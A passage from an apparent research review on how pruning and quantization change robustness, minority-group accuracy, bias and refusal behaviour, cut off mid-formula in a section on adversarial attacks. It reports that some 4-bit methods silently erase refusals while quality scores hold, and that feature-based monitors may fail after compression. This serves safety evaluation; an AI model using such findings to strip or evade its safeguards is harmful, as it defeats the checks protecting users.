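Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, found a larger cost in BERT, an early language model with 109 million parameters. One of their tasks, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. Models can do well on it by checking whether the two sentences share words. HANS, a set of 30,000 artificial examples, penalises that shortcut. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "the judge thanked the lawyer", although the words are identical. Du and colleagues removed the smallest weights while training BERT on MNLI, and averaged three runs:

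| Weights removed | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% |

Guessing gives about 50% on HANS, so the original model was only 9.8 points better than chance. Removing 40% of its weights cut that margin by more than half and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.2 points. Removing 28 of the model's 144 attention heads had a similar effect. Three versions with different heads missing scored 84.0% to 84.2% on MNLI and 53.7% to 55.5% on HANS.

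Accuracy fell less on two other tasks, fact checking and recognising questions with the same meaning. With 40% of the weights removed, accuracy on their four shifted test sets fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Three of those sets have only about 700 examples each, too few to measure such small differences reliably.

The HANS result is what one would expect if pruning removes weakly relevant features. Shared words already predict most MNLI answers, so a feature that tracks who did what to whom adds little accuracy on MNLI, and further training on MNLI would do little to restore it. Consistent with this, the pruned models lost more accuracy on MNLI's own hard examples than on those a shortcut can solve. However, Du and colleagues did not look for the missing features inside the model, so this explanation remains untested.

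### A robot policy that passed its standard test

The same pattern appears in a much newer and larger model. In *SPAR*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) pruned π0.5, which controls a robot's movements using camera images and a written instruction. Of its 3.37 billion parameters, 2.34 billion are in a language model. They reduced the width of the running total that the language model's layers share and the number of neurons in each block. In the best-performing version, they aimed to keep 90% of the width and 10% of the neurons, which removed about 68% of the language model's parameters.

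They then retrained the pruned model on demonstrations and improved it further with reinforcement learning, in which it practised in simulation and received a reward for completing each task. The original model also received reinforcement learning. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the pruned model succeeded 97.80% of the time and the original 97.70%. LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions of such tasks, and there the two models differed:

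| What changed | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting state | 77.9% | 62.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| Sensor noise | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Background | 96.2% | 91.8% |
| Layout of objects | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Camera position | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| Lighting | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| All changes together | 84.45% | 78.20% |

The overall gap of 6.25 points is an average of losses that range from 16 points to none, so it can differ greatly from the loss under the shift that matters for a particular use. For example, a robot in a home would face changes in starting position that a factory robot might never face.

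Heavier pruning widened the gap between scores on the standard LIBERO test and on LIBERO-Plus. With about 75% of the language model's parameters removed, the model still scored 97.55% on LIBERO but only 73.14% on LIBERO-Plus. LIBERO is too easy to separate these models, since nearly all score close to perfect.

Tests on a physical robot are less informative. A differently pruned model, without reinforcement learning, succeeded in 76 of 120 trials, compared with 85 of 120 for the original. With so few trials, the 7.5-point difference has a 95% interval of about 12 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

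### Choosing an answer and writing one

The measured effect of pruning a language model also depends on whether the model has to choose an answer or write one. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Its average score on multiple-choice tests rose slightly, from 69.3 to 69.8, but its average on tests that required it to write an answer or a program fell from 22.3 to 13.2. Removing eight blocks of neurons instead lowered the multiple-choice average to 64.3 and the average on the written tests to 0.8. The model then solved none of a set of school mathematics problems, while the original had solved 48.4% of them.

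He and colleagues trace the difference to the last steps of the computation. In most layers, pruning barely changed the direction of the internal activations or of the logits computed from them. But converting logits to probabilities can magnify small changes, because raising a word's logit by one multiplies its probability relative to any other word's by about 2.7. A multiple-choice test depends only on the order of a few options, which small changes seldom alter. When a model writes freely, it chooses from its whole vocabulary, and small changes can shift a lot of probability to the wrong words.

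Each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, so errors can accumulate. If a pruned model had a 1% chance at each word of making an error that ruins the answer, it would succeed on 99% of one-word answers but only 37% of 100-word answers.

Although these tests did not use shifted data in the usual sense, generating text creates its own shift, because after an early mistake the pruned model has to continue from text that the original would not have written. A robustness test that uses only multiple-choice questions could therefore miss much of the damage.

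### Studies that find no cost or a gain

Several studies of image classifiers reach the opposite conclusion. Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, removed weights, filters or channels (the outputs of filters) from networks trained on CIFAR-10. They pruned in steps of ten percentage points up to 70% and retrained each network for 40 epochs, or passes through the training data. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C stayed the same or improved, except in ResNet-164, which began to lose accuracy when they removed about 60% of its channels.

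The pruning percentages do not always refer to the whole network. In ResNet-110, Mitra and colleagues pruned filters only from the first layer of each block in the first of three stages, so "70%" means 70% of the filters in those layers. The result therefore supports light pruning of filters better than heavy pruning.

Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, removed half the weights from three networks. For each kind of corruption, they measured the pruned network's error as a percentage of the original network's error. These percentages averaged 88.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 98.0% on CIFAR-100-C, so the pruned networks made fewer errors on corrupted images, though they had also become more accurate on ordinary ones.

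The strongest case that pruning can improve accuracy on shifted data comes from Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*. They compared six pruning methods on five networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights and training five copies of each combination. The two traditional methods, one that prunes once after training and one that prunes gradually during it, both reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, especially when they removed most of the weights.

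The other four methods grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could do as well if trained alone. Two of them use rewinding. After each round of pruning, they restart the schedule that controls how fast the network learns, and one also resets the weights to values from early in training. Both gave moderate gains on ordinary and corrupted images. The remaining two never train the weights. They start from random weights and use the training data only to choose which to delete. These two gave the largest gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

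Diffenderfer and colleagues then combined six pruned networks, three trained on images with added noise and three on images with other alterations. For each batch of 100 test images, a selector chose the group whose training images were most similar to the batch in fine and coarse detail. The ensemble reached 96.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92.75% on CIFAR-10-C. The previous best method had scored 94.93% and 92.17% and used almost twice as much memory. The ensemble is a good use of the space that pruning saves, but it doesn't show that removing redundancy helps, because using several networks restores some of the overlap that pruning removed within each one.

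Some of the same researchers later released RobustNets, a public collection of CIFAR-10 networks that differ in pruning method and training data. In the accompanying study, *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) measured effective robustness in the residual form, as distance from the fitted line. Some pruned networks were well above the line on certain corruptions. No single property of the networks consistently explained this, and the researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

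### How much is removed, and in what units

Some of the disagreement comes from how much each study pruned. Mitra and colleagues trained networks for 160 epochs, pruned them once and retrained them for 40 epochs at the final learning rate, and one of the traditional methods that Diffenderfer and colleagues tested follows the same schedule. But Mitra and colleagues removed at most 70% of the weights and found that this did not hurt performance, while Diffenderfer and colleagues removed up to 95% and found the clearest drops in performance near that limit.

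No pruning percentage is safe for every network. Removing only 20% of BERT's weights lowered its score on HANS by 4.3 points. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 often have spare capacity, and Doimo and colleagues found copies of features only in networks that could fit all their training data. BERT learned from a much broader range of text before its training on MNLI, so more of its weights may carry information that no other weight duplicates. Diffenderfer and colleagues likewise argue that pruning improves robustness only when the original network is large enough. WRN16-8 fits this explanation, but VGG16, which is also large, lost 17 points of prune potential on corrupted images.

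Removing whole units tends to do more harm than removing the same share of individual weights. *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs* (Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2021) found this on shifted images, and the only failure in Mitra and colleagues' tests came from removing channels. Deleting a filter removes every weight in it, including any that are important. However, removing scattered weights speeds up the network only on hardware or software designed for sparse calculations.

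### How the network is retrained

Rewinding methods also train for much longer. According to the supplement to *A Winning Hand*, a method that trains for $T$ epochs, prunes $n$ times and rewinds to epoch $r$ each time uses $(n+1)T - nr$ epochs in total. With their settings, a network that has lost 95% of its weights has had

$$14 \times 160 - 13 \times 12 = 2{,}084$$

epochs of training. Most of the unpruned networks in the comparison had 160. Part of the gain from rewinding could therefore come from extra training instead of pruning.

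The supplement partly addresses whether longer training explains the gains. Restarting the learning-rate schedule in a traditional method with extended retraining raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 70.9% to 72.6%. The largest gains came from combining rewinding with several rounds of pruning, which also made training longer. The right comparison would be an unpruned network trained for 2,084 epochs. Longer training can't explain the gains from the methods that leave the weights random, since those methods used only 250 epochs.

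Rewinding does not guarantee robustness either. Liebenwein and colleagues restarted the full learning-rate schedule after every round, which is essentially one of the two rewinding methods, and still found that pruning reduced robustness. Differences in how studies measure robustness may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose pruning raises accuracy by 3 points on blurred images and lowers it by 1 point on noisy ones. Average accuracy rises, so the network looks more robust, but it has been pruned beyond its prune potential on noisy images.

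The data used for retraining matter as much as how long retraining lasts. Retraining on the original data can restore what those data require, but a weakly relevant feature by definition adds nothing on those data. More varied data can make such a feature useful again. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine kinds of corruption in both training and retraining, pruned networks performed much better on other kinds, though prune potential still fell sharply for some of them. Both the training and test corruptions included noise, blur, weather and digital effects, so the test shift was not entirely new. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against any pruning if unexpected shifts may occur, and recommend pruning fully only if training can account for every shift.

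Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the robot policy. It raised the pruned model's LIBERO-Plus score from 72.68% by 5.5 points and the unpruned model's by only 0.5, closing about half of the gap between them. The training probably exposed the pruned model to situations missing from the demonstrations, including the results of its own mistakes.

Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, also makes the data more varied. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with strong augmentation on 100 kinds of object and then removed half its weights. Its error rose only from 20.6% to 20.8% on corrupted images, but from 40.9% to 45.0% on artistic renditions. The augmentation may have protected the network only against changes similar to those it made to the training images.

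### Which shift the test uses

Image corruptions also differ in spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. A change in overall brightness has low frequency because it affects large areas evenly. Random noise has a lot of high-frequency content because neighbouring pixels change independently.

In the RobustNets study, pruned networks' accuracy on clean images predicted their accuracy under low-frequency corruptions very well. For brightness changes, lines fitted to the two accuracies explained 89% to 97% of the variation, depending on the type of pruning. For Gaussian noise, the lines explained only 10% to 47%. Among networks with random weights, those that were less accurate on clean images tended to be more accurate on noisy ones.

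Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the effect of frequency directly by adding a faint wave pattern of one frequency at a time to each test image. The network they tested had lost 80% of its weights. The pruning methods that leave weights random reduced the error rate at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 percentage points. Traditional pruning increased it at many frequencies, by 10 points in some cases. Tests that use mostly noise can therefore show a large gain or a clear loss depending on the pruning method, while tests of brightness may show almost no effect.

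Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy explained 94% of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise among networks trained on images with such noise added, compared with 23% among networks trained without augmentation. The architectures also differed less in effective robustness with augmentation. Training on the relevant kind of noise seems to remove much of the difference that pruning would otherwise make.

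These gains may not extend to natural shifts. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs with the same classes as CIFAR-10, accuracy mostly tracked accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set for all three types of pruning. The evidence that pruning can improve robustness comes mainly from tests on small images with artificial corruptions.

### Equal accuracy or equal size

Da Silva and colleagues' pruned networks became better classifiers in general, with no sign of extra robustness. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy on ordinary images rose from 85.2% to 88.2%, which cut errors by about 20%, while errors on corrupted images fell by only 12%. On CIFAR-100, the reductions were about 3% and 2% respectively. Extra training may explain the general improvement, because Da Silva and colleagues let the pruning runs continue to the end but stopped the other training stages early when progress stalled.

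The same adjustment can make an apparent cost disappear. Hoffmann and colleagues' pruned ResNet50 lost 4.1 points on artistic renditions, but its ordinary accuracy had also fallen, from 93.8% to 92.7%. That multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.84. If the trend for renditions has a slope of 1 on the scale of log odds, the same factor applies there:

$$\frac{59.1}{40.9} \times 0.84 \approx 1.21, \qquad \frac{1.21}{1 + 1.21} \approx 55\%$$

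The pruned network scored 55.0%. It lost no effective robustness by the residual measure, but it did by the ratio measure, which fell from 0.63 to 0.59. The slope is an assumption, but lower ordinary accuracy would still explain most of the drop in its score if the slope were modestly different.

A pruned model almost exactly matched the original on the standard test but did about 5 or 6 points worse on the shifted one, in both the HANS and LIBERO-Plus comparisons. Lower standard accuracy therefore can't explain these losses, which are the clearest evidence that pruning can make a network less robust to shift. Methods that use rewinding also matched the original network's standard accuracy, and they did better on corrupted images, but the amount of training differed in those comparisons.

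Someone who needs a model to fit on a small device faces another choice, between a large network that has been pruned and a small one trained normally. Here pruning does well. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their pruned ResNet50 with an unpruned ResNet18 of the same size:

| Error rate | Pruned ResNet50 | Unpruned ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 7.3% | 13.0% |
| Corrupted images | 20.8% | 28.0% |
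| Artistic renditions | 45.0% | 53.6% |

Du and colleagues found similar results. With about 65 million parameters left, pruned BERT scored 84.0% on MNLI and 54.7% on HANS. A smaller version of BERT with 66 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 81.6% and 52.2%. A pruned network can thus be less robust than the original but more robust than a network of similar size trained from scratch.

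### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Existing studies mostly compare scoring rules, so they can't show which kind of overlap was responsible for a gain or loss under distribution shift. A decisive experiment would prune one trained network to the same size in several ways. One version would lose duplicate neurons, and another would lose weakly relevant features, which researchers could find by hiding the stronger cues in a separate set of images. Further versions would lose their smallest weights or a random selection.

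The pruned network, the original and an unpruned network of the pruned network's size would all need the same retraining data, augmentation and number of training steps. Researchers would compare the pruned and original networks at equal in-distribution accuracy, on a test hard enough for differences to show. They would repeat the procedure from several random starting points, because a single training run can be unusually good or bad.

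A study should choose its shifts before seeing any results and report the results for each shift separately. The shifts should include noise, low-frequency changes, new photographs and images with one cue hidden. Tests of a language model should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. If the earlier account of overlap is right, deleting duplicates should mainly reduce performance on noisy images, while deleting weakly relevant features should mainly reduce it when the main cue is missing.

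## Rare cases, minority groups and safety training under compression

A compressed network can match the original's average accuracy and still fail on different examples. Suppose 1% of the test images show zebra foals with brown stripes. Compression lowers accuracy on the foals from 80% to 40% and changes nothing else. The average falls by only

$$0.01 \times (80 - 40) = 0.4 \text{ points}$$

On a test of 10,000 images, that is 40 extra errors, about the size of the sampling error in the average. If the network also gains 0.4 points on the other 99% of images, the average doesn't change.

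Pruning can cause this kind of loss because most methods score a weight by its average effect. Suppose one feature detects brown stripes, and the network would misclassify every foal without it. Deleting the feature lowers average accuracy by 0.8 points, so it looks almost redundant, even though nothing else in the network can replace it.

Compression can also change individual answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which quantization changed 5% to 13.6% of language models' answers in these ways, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. If 6% of answers go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, 10% of answers change but accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points.

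### The images that pruning changes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the images that pruning affects most. They trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each level of pruning and found each group's most common answer for every test image. If the pruned group's usual answer differed from the unpruned group's, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar. Neither answer has to be correct. They also tested whether each of the 1,000 classes had gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall average:

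| Compression | Accuracy | Classes that shifted | Images whose usual answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 70% of the weights lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points but changed accuracy on more than a third of the classes. The classes that fell behind lost more, on average, than the others gained.

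The smallest numbers in the table are probably noise. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so it would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet the table lists 58 classes and 2,019 images for it, probably because each method had its own newly trained group of networks. Compared with this level of noise, 30% pruning had no clear effect, while 70% and 90% pruning had large effects.

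Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning. But they mainly compare 8-bit quantization with 90% pruning, and the accuracies of the two differ by almost 4 points. Quantization's advantage disappears at an equal accuracy of 76.46%, where pruning shifted accuracy on 68 classes and 8-bit quantization shifted it on 119.

They then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without telling them which ones pruning had changed:

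| What people saw | Changed images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, or too little information to label | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects | 59% | 40% |
| A fine distinction between similar classes | 44% | 9% |
| A cartoon, painting or sculpture | 6% | 3% |
| Blur, low contrast or other corruption | 14% | 14% |

Some of these changes are harmless. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, switching from one answer to the other is hardly an error. Unpruned networks also got only 40% of the changed images right, partly because the method picks out images on which networks were already close to a tie between labels. The result for fine distinctions is better evidence of a real loss, since telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab may depend on a feature that is useful for few other images.

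In the workshop paper *What Does a Pruned Deep Neural Network "Forget"?* (2020), Hooker and colleagues connected these images to minority groups. Their networks judged whether people in celebrity photographs had blond hair. Only 62 of the 19,962 test images showed older men with blond hair, and this group was over-represented among the images whose predicted label changed after pruning. A network could get all 62 wrong and lose only 0.3 points of average accuracy. Accuracy on such a small group is also hard to measure. If it is near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way.

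### Classes that start below average

Pruning can widen the gaps between classes even when all of them are equally common. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, measured recall, the share of a class's examples that a network classifies correctly. They expressed each class's gap relative to overall accuracy:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{recall} - \text{accuracy}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

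In their example, two classes have recalls of 90% and 70%, so overall accuracy is 80%. Pruning lowers overall accuracy to 60% and the recalls to 70% and 50%, which leaves the weaker class at what random guessing between two classes would give. The classes are still 20 points apart, but each class's distance from overall accuracy, as a fraction of that accuracy, has grown from 10/80 to 10/60, a factor of 1.33.

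Good and colleagues pruned image classifiers to between a half and a fiftieth of their original size, training 30 networks for each setting. Heavy pruning widened the relative gaps in recall between classes, especially on harder datasets, leaving classes with below-average recall further behind. Light pruning narrowed the gaps, though part of this may be regression to the mean, because a class that scored unusually low in one training run will tend to score closer to the average after any retraining. Random pruning narrowed the relative gaps at every level, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that a network is better.

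### Worst groups in compressed CLIP models

Within a class, some groups can also have more misleading backgrounds than others. In the Waterbirds dataset, water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land, so a water bird photographed on land belongs to a difficult minority group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group scores lowest.

*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026) measured robustness on eight datasets using CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The compression methods discarded half of each image's 256 patches and left the model's weights unchanged, so the results concern lost input more than lost features.

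Averaged over the datasets, five standard methods changed worst-group accuracy by between −7.1% and +2.3% of its original value. One of them, PatchRank, lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.2% even though it raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 80.8%.

Two other methods reduced worst-group accuracy by about a third. One kept the patches that best matched a text description such as "a photo of a bird". On Waterbirds, the background matched that description better than the bird did, so the method tended to keep background patches. The other method blanked out what it identified as background. It raised worst-group accuracy by 82.5% on one dataset and lowered it by 70% on another. An ordinary test of average accuracy would have revealed both problems, since average accuracy fell to 59.1% and 48.2%.

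### Rare facts and weak features

Language models also tend to lose rare knowledge first. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, including two pruning methods and one quantization method. For each fact that the intact model knew, they measured how often the damaged versions still got it right.

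The damaged model tended to keep naming a capital correctly for longer if the capital and its country often appeared together in a large collection of training text (median rank correlation 0.42). Frequency barely mattered for codes that the model only had to look up in its prompt (0.08). When the model named the wrong capital, it usually chose a more common one. Its answers stayed fluent, and its confidence fell more slowly than its accuracy, so a user would get little warning of the errors.

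The facts that failed under random damage were mostly the same ones that failed under pruning and quantization, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. This suggests that some facts had weak support in the original model and that their loss is not specific to compression.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, seem to find the opposite, that compressed models keep their knowledge and lose their reasoning. With half its weights removed by one method, Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. But the knowledge tests are multiple-choice. On one of them, MMLU, the score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, and guessing alone would give 25%. The model therefore kept only 43% of its advantage over guessing:

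$$\frac{40.6 - 25}{61.4 - 25} \approx 0.43$$

Rarity does not make an internal feature fragile in the same way. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a sparse autoencoder to read about 7,000 active features from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Duan compared each feature's activations on the same text before and after quantization, and counted it as surviving if the two sets had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better:

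| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, 18.7% of the features degraded, although perplexity improved. All of the degraded features kept a correlation of at least 0.5, so quantization had not destroyed them. The perplexity improvement may be unreliable because the tests seem to have suited the model poorly. The original model's perplexity was 459 on this test and 46 on a second test with longer context, both high for such a model.

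A feature's strength predicted its survival much better than its rarity did. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the quarter with the highest peak activations survived, compared with 5% in the lowest quarter. Rarer features were no more fragile once Duan allowed for strength. A rare feature may respond strongly when its subject comes up, while a rare fact may depend on a small difference between two possible answers.

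Duan also compared quantization with pruning at roughly equal perplexity. Deleting 16% of the weights left 61% of features below the survival threshold, compared with 49% for 6-bit quantization, though the pruned model's perplexity was slightly worse. The order of features from least to most damaged was almost the same under both methods, with a correlation of 0.98. Anyone who monitors a model using features found before compression would therefore need to recheck them after either method.

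### Do safeguards fail early?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully and avoid biased answers. Ordinary tests rarely call for a refusal. Many compression methods also decide what to change by measuring how each change affects the model's performance on sample text, often ordinary web pages. The parts of a model that produce refusals could therefore look redundant.

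Early evidence suggested that the type of compression matters. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested the safety and trustworthiness of models compressed in several ways. They found that a 4-bit model kept the original's trustworthiness, while removing half the weights or quantizing to 3 bits reduced it significantly. Moderate quantization also improved some ethics and fairness scores.

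Later measurements show that the number of bits is a poor guide. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar counted a loss of refusals as hidden if the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while the quality of the model's text improved or fell by no more than 2 points. GGUF is a file format for running models on local machines, and AWQ and GPTQ are two common 4-bit methods:

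| Quantization | Versions tested | Hidden losses | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The last column uses an AI judge's labels. Kadadekar's count for identifying hidden losses gave larger falls, of 12 to 68 points, so the 3-bit case is marginal. The large losses under AWQ and GPTQ are much clearer. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, refusals fell by more than 60 points under both methods while the quality score rose by 8. That score mostly reflects how closely the text resembles a reference text, so models with equal scores may not be equally capable.

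Kadadekar also found that the internal direction associated with refusal hardly changed in any quantized version, including those that had largely stopped refusing. An intact safety feature therefore doesn't show that the behavior has survived.

Other safeguards can fail separately from knowledge. Von Rad and colleagues used BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes when they answer questions:

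| Model and compression | Knowledge score kept | BBQ score (original) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit AWQ | 99.8% | 76.1 (79.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit weights and activations | 97.2% | 56.8 (79.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, half the weights removed (SparseGPT) | 85.5% | 51.0 (79.2) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, half the weights removed (SparseGPT) | 93.4% | 81.3 (83.1) |

The 8-bit Llama model kept nearly all its knowledge score but lost 22 points on the BBQ bias benchmark. When pruned with the same method, Llama lost 28 points and Qwen lost only 2. These losses could partly reflect poorer reading comprehension rather than increased bias.

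### Pruning and quantization at equal capability

Many people conclude that pruning harms safety more than quantization does. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals dropped sharply as pruning rose from 30% to 50% of the weights, while 4-bit quantization preserved refusals better. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 10% to 20% of the weights destabilized refusals in small models.

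Neither comparison holds capability fixed. In the UniComp results, pruned Llama models were much less capable than the 4-bit ones, so a gap in safety could be part of a general decline. A fair test would prune a model until it was as capable as the quantized version and then compare refusals. Hooker and colleagues' equal-accuracy figures and Duan's equal-perplexity comparison come closest to this design, but they measured classes and features rather than refusals. The claim that pruning is inherently worse for safety than quantization remains unproven until someone runs the same comparison on safeguards.

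Which parts of a network are pruned may matter as much as how much is pruned. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), pruning designed to protect safety behavior gave refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning with the same amount of compute. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a pruning method that significantly reduced harmful outputs while largely preserving usefulness, whereas indiscriminately pruning 3% of the weights cut the usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70.

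### When safety scores stay the same

Good evidence suggests that moderate compression is safe in many cases. In Kadadekar's study, none of the 22 GGUF versions with at least 4 bits had a hidden loss, and their refusal rates changed by less than 3 points. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen refusals, although a model that refuses more often may also be refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

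A safety score is an average, so it can stay the same while individual responses change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* cites Hua and colleagues' tests of 50 quantized models, in which up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Responses to borderline requests, where a refusal is already uncertain, may therefore be the first to change. Kadadekar's study used single questions in English, so it did not test longer conversations or other languages.

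### What a safety evaluation must test separately

Evaluators need to test the exact version that people will use, since two 4-bit versions of one model can behave very differently. Results from a smaller model are no substitute, as Gupta and colleagues found that internal repair weakened in larger ones. Alongside capability, an evaluation should report separate results for:

- harmful requests, including attempts to talk the model out of refusing, with incoherent answers counted separately from refusals
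- harmless requests that sound harmful
- truthfulness, bias and the protection of private information
- the minority groups and rare facts that matter for the model's intended use
- any monitor that reads the model's internal features

Evaluators should also compare individual answers before and after compression, because gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others. They need enough examples from each group to detect a loss. A model that refuses all of 300 independently chosen harmful requests could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

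## Why concentrated weights are easier to attack

Ordinary tests don't measure how a compressed network performs on inputs chosen to do the most damage. Filter pruning and low-rank approximation work best on a layer whose weight is already concentrated in a few neurons or directions, and an attacker can target those. But deleting scattered weights sometimes makes a network harder to attack, so the effect of compression depends on where the weight is concentrated.

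### Measuring how far an attack can move the output

An attacker can usually change an image only by a limited amount. One common limit applies to the change in each pixel, often 8/255 of the brightness range. Another applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Tiny changes to each pixel can add up. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a neuron gives each of them a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves every number by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the neuron's output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the output by about 0.017.

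The Lipschitz constant measures the worst case. For a function $g$, it is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|g(x_1) - g(x_2)\| \le K \, \|x_1 - x_2\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If $K$ is 6, moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.6.

This gives a guarantee, which *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses in its analysis. Suppose "zebra" leads every other class by at least 3 points, and the Lipschitz constant of each lead is at most 6. Then no change to the image shorter than 3/6 = 0.5 can alter the answer. Doubling all the scores would double both the leads and their constants, leaving the guarantee the same. A high constant doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, because the function may be steep only far from real images.

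Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network (*Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, 2021), so researchers mostly rely on upper bounds. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that two robust training methods significantly lowered the constant in networks that read handwritten digits.

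### The same total weight, spread out or concentrated

A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, $W$. This is the same as splitting the input into parts along perpendicular directions, multiplying each part by a number called a singular value, and sending it out along a new direction. The largest singular value is therefore the most $W$ can stretch any change in the input. The nonlinear step that usually follows sets negative numbers to zero, which never increases the distance between two inputs.

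The Frobenius norm measures the total amount of weight. It is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and also of all the squared singular values. Here are three layers with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a Frobenius norm of 10:

| Singular values | Largest possible stretch | Typical stretch of a random change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equal to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two equal to 7.07, the rest zero | 7.07 | 1 |
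| One of 9.90, one of 1.41, the rest zero | 9.90 | 1 |

Low-rank approximation can cut each of the bottom two layers from 10,000 weights to 400 without loss. But an attacker who finds the strongest direction can move these layers' outputs seven to ten times as far as the first layer's. Random noise has about the same effect on all three layers, so testing with random noise alone would not reveal the difference.

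A layer that strongly amplifies one direction helps the attacker only if it amplifies the attack more than the image. If the evidence for "zebra" lies along the same direction as the attack, the layer amplifies both. Experiments therefore need to compare the change the attack causes inside the network with the size of the original signal.

### A bound based on compressibility

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, express this argument as a bound on the largest singular value, $\|W\|_2$:

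$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k} \cdot \|W\|_F$$

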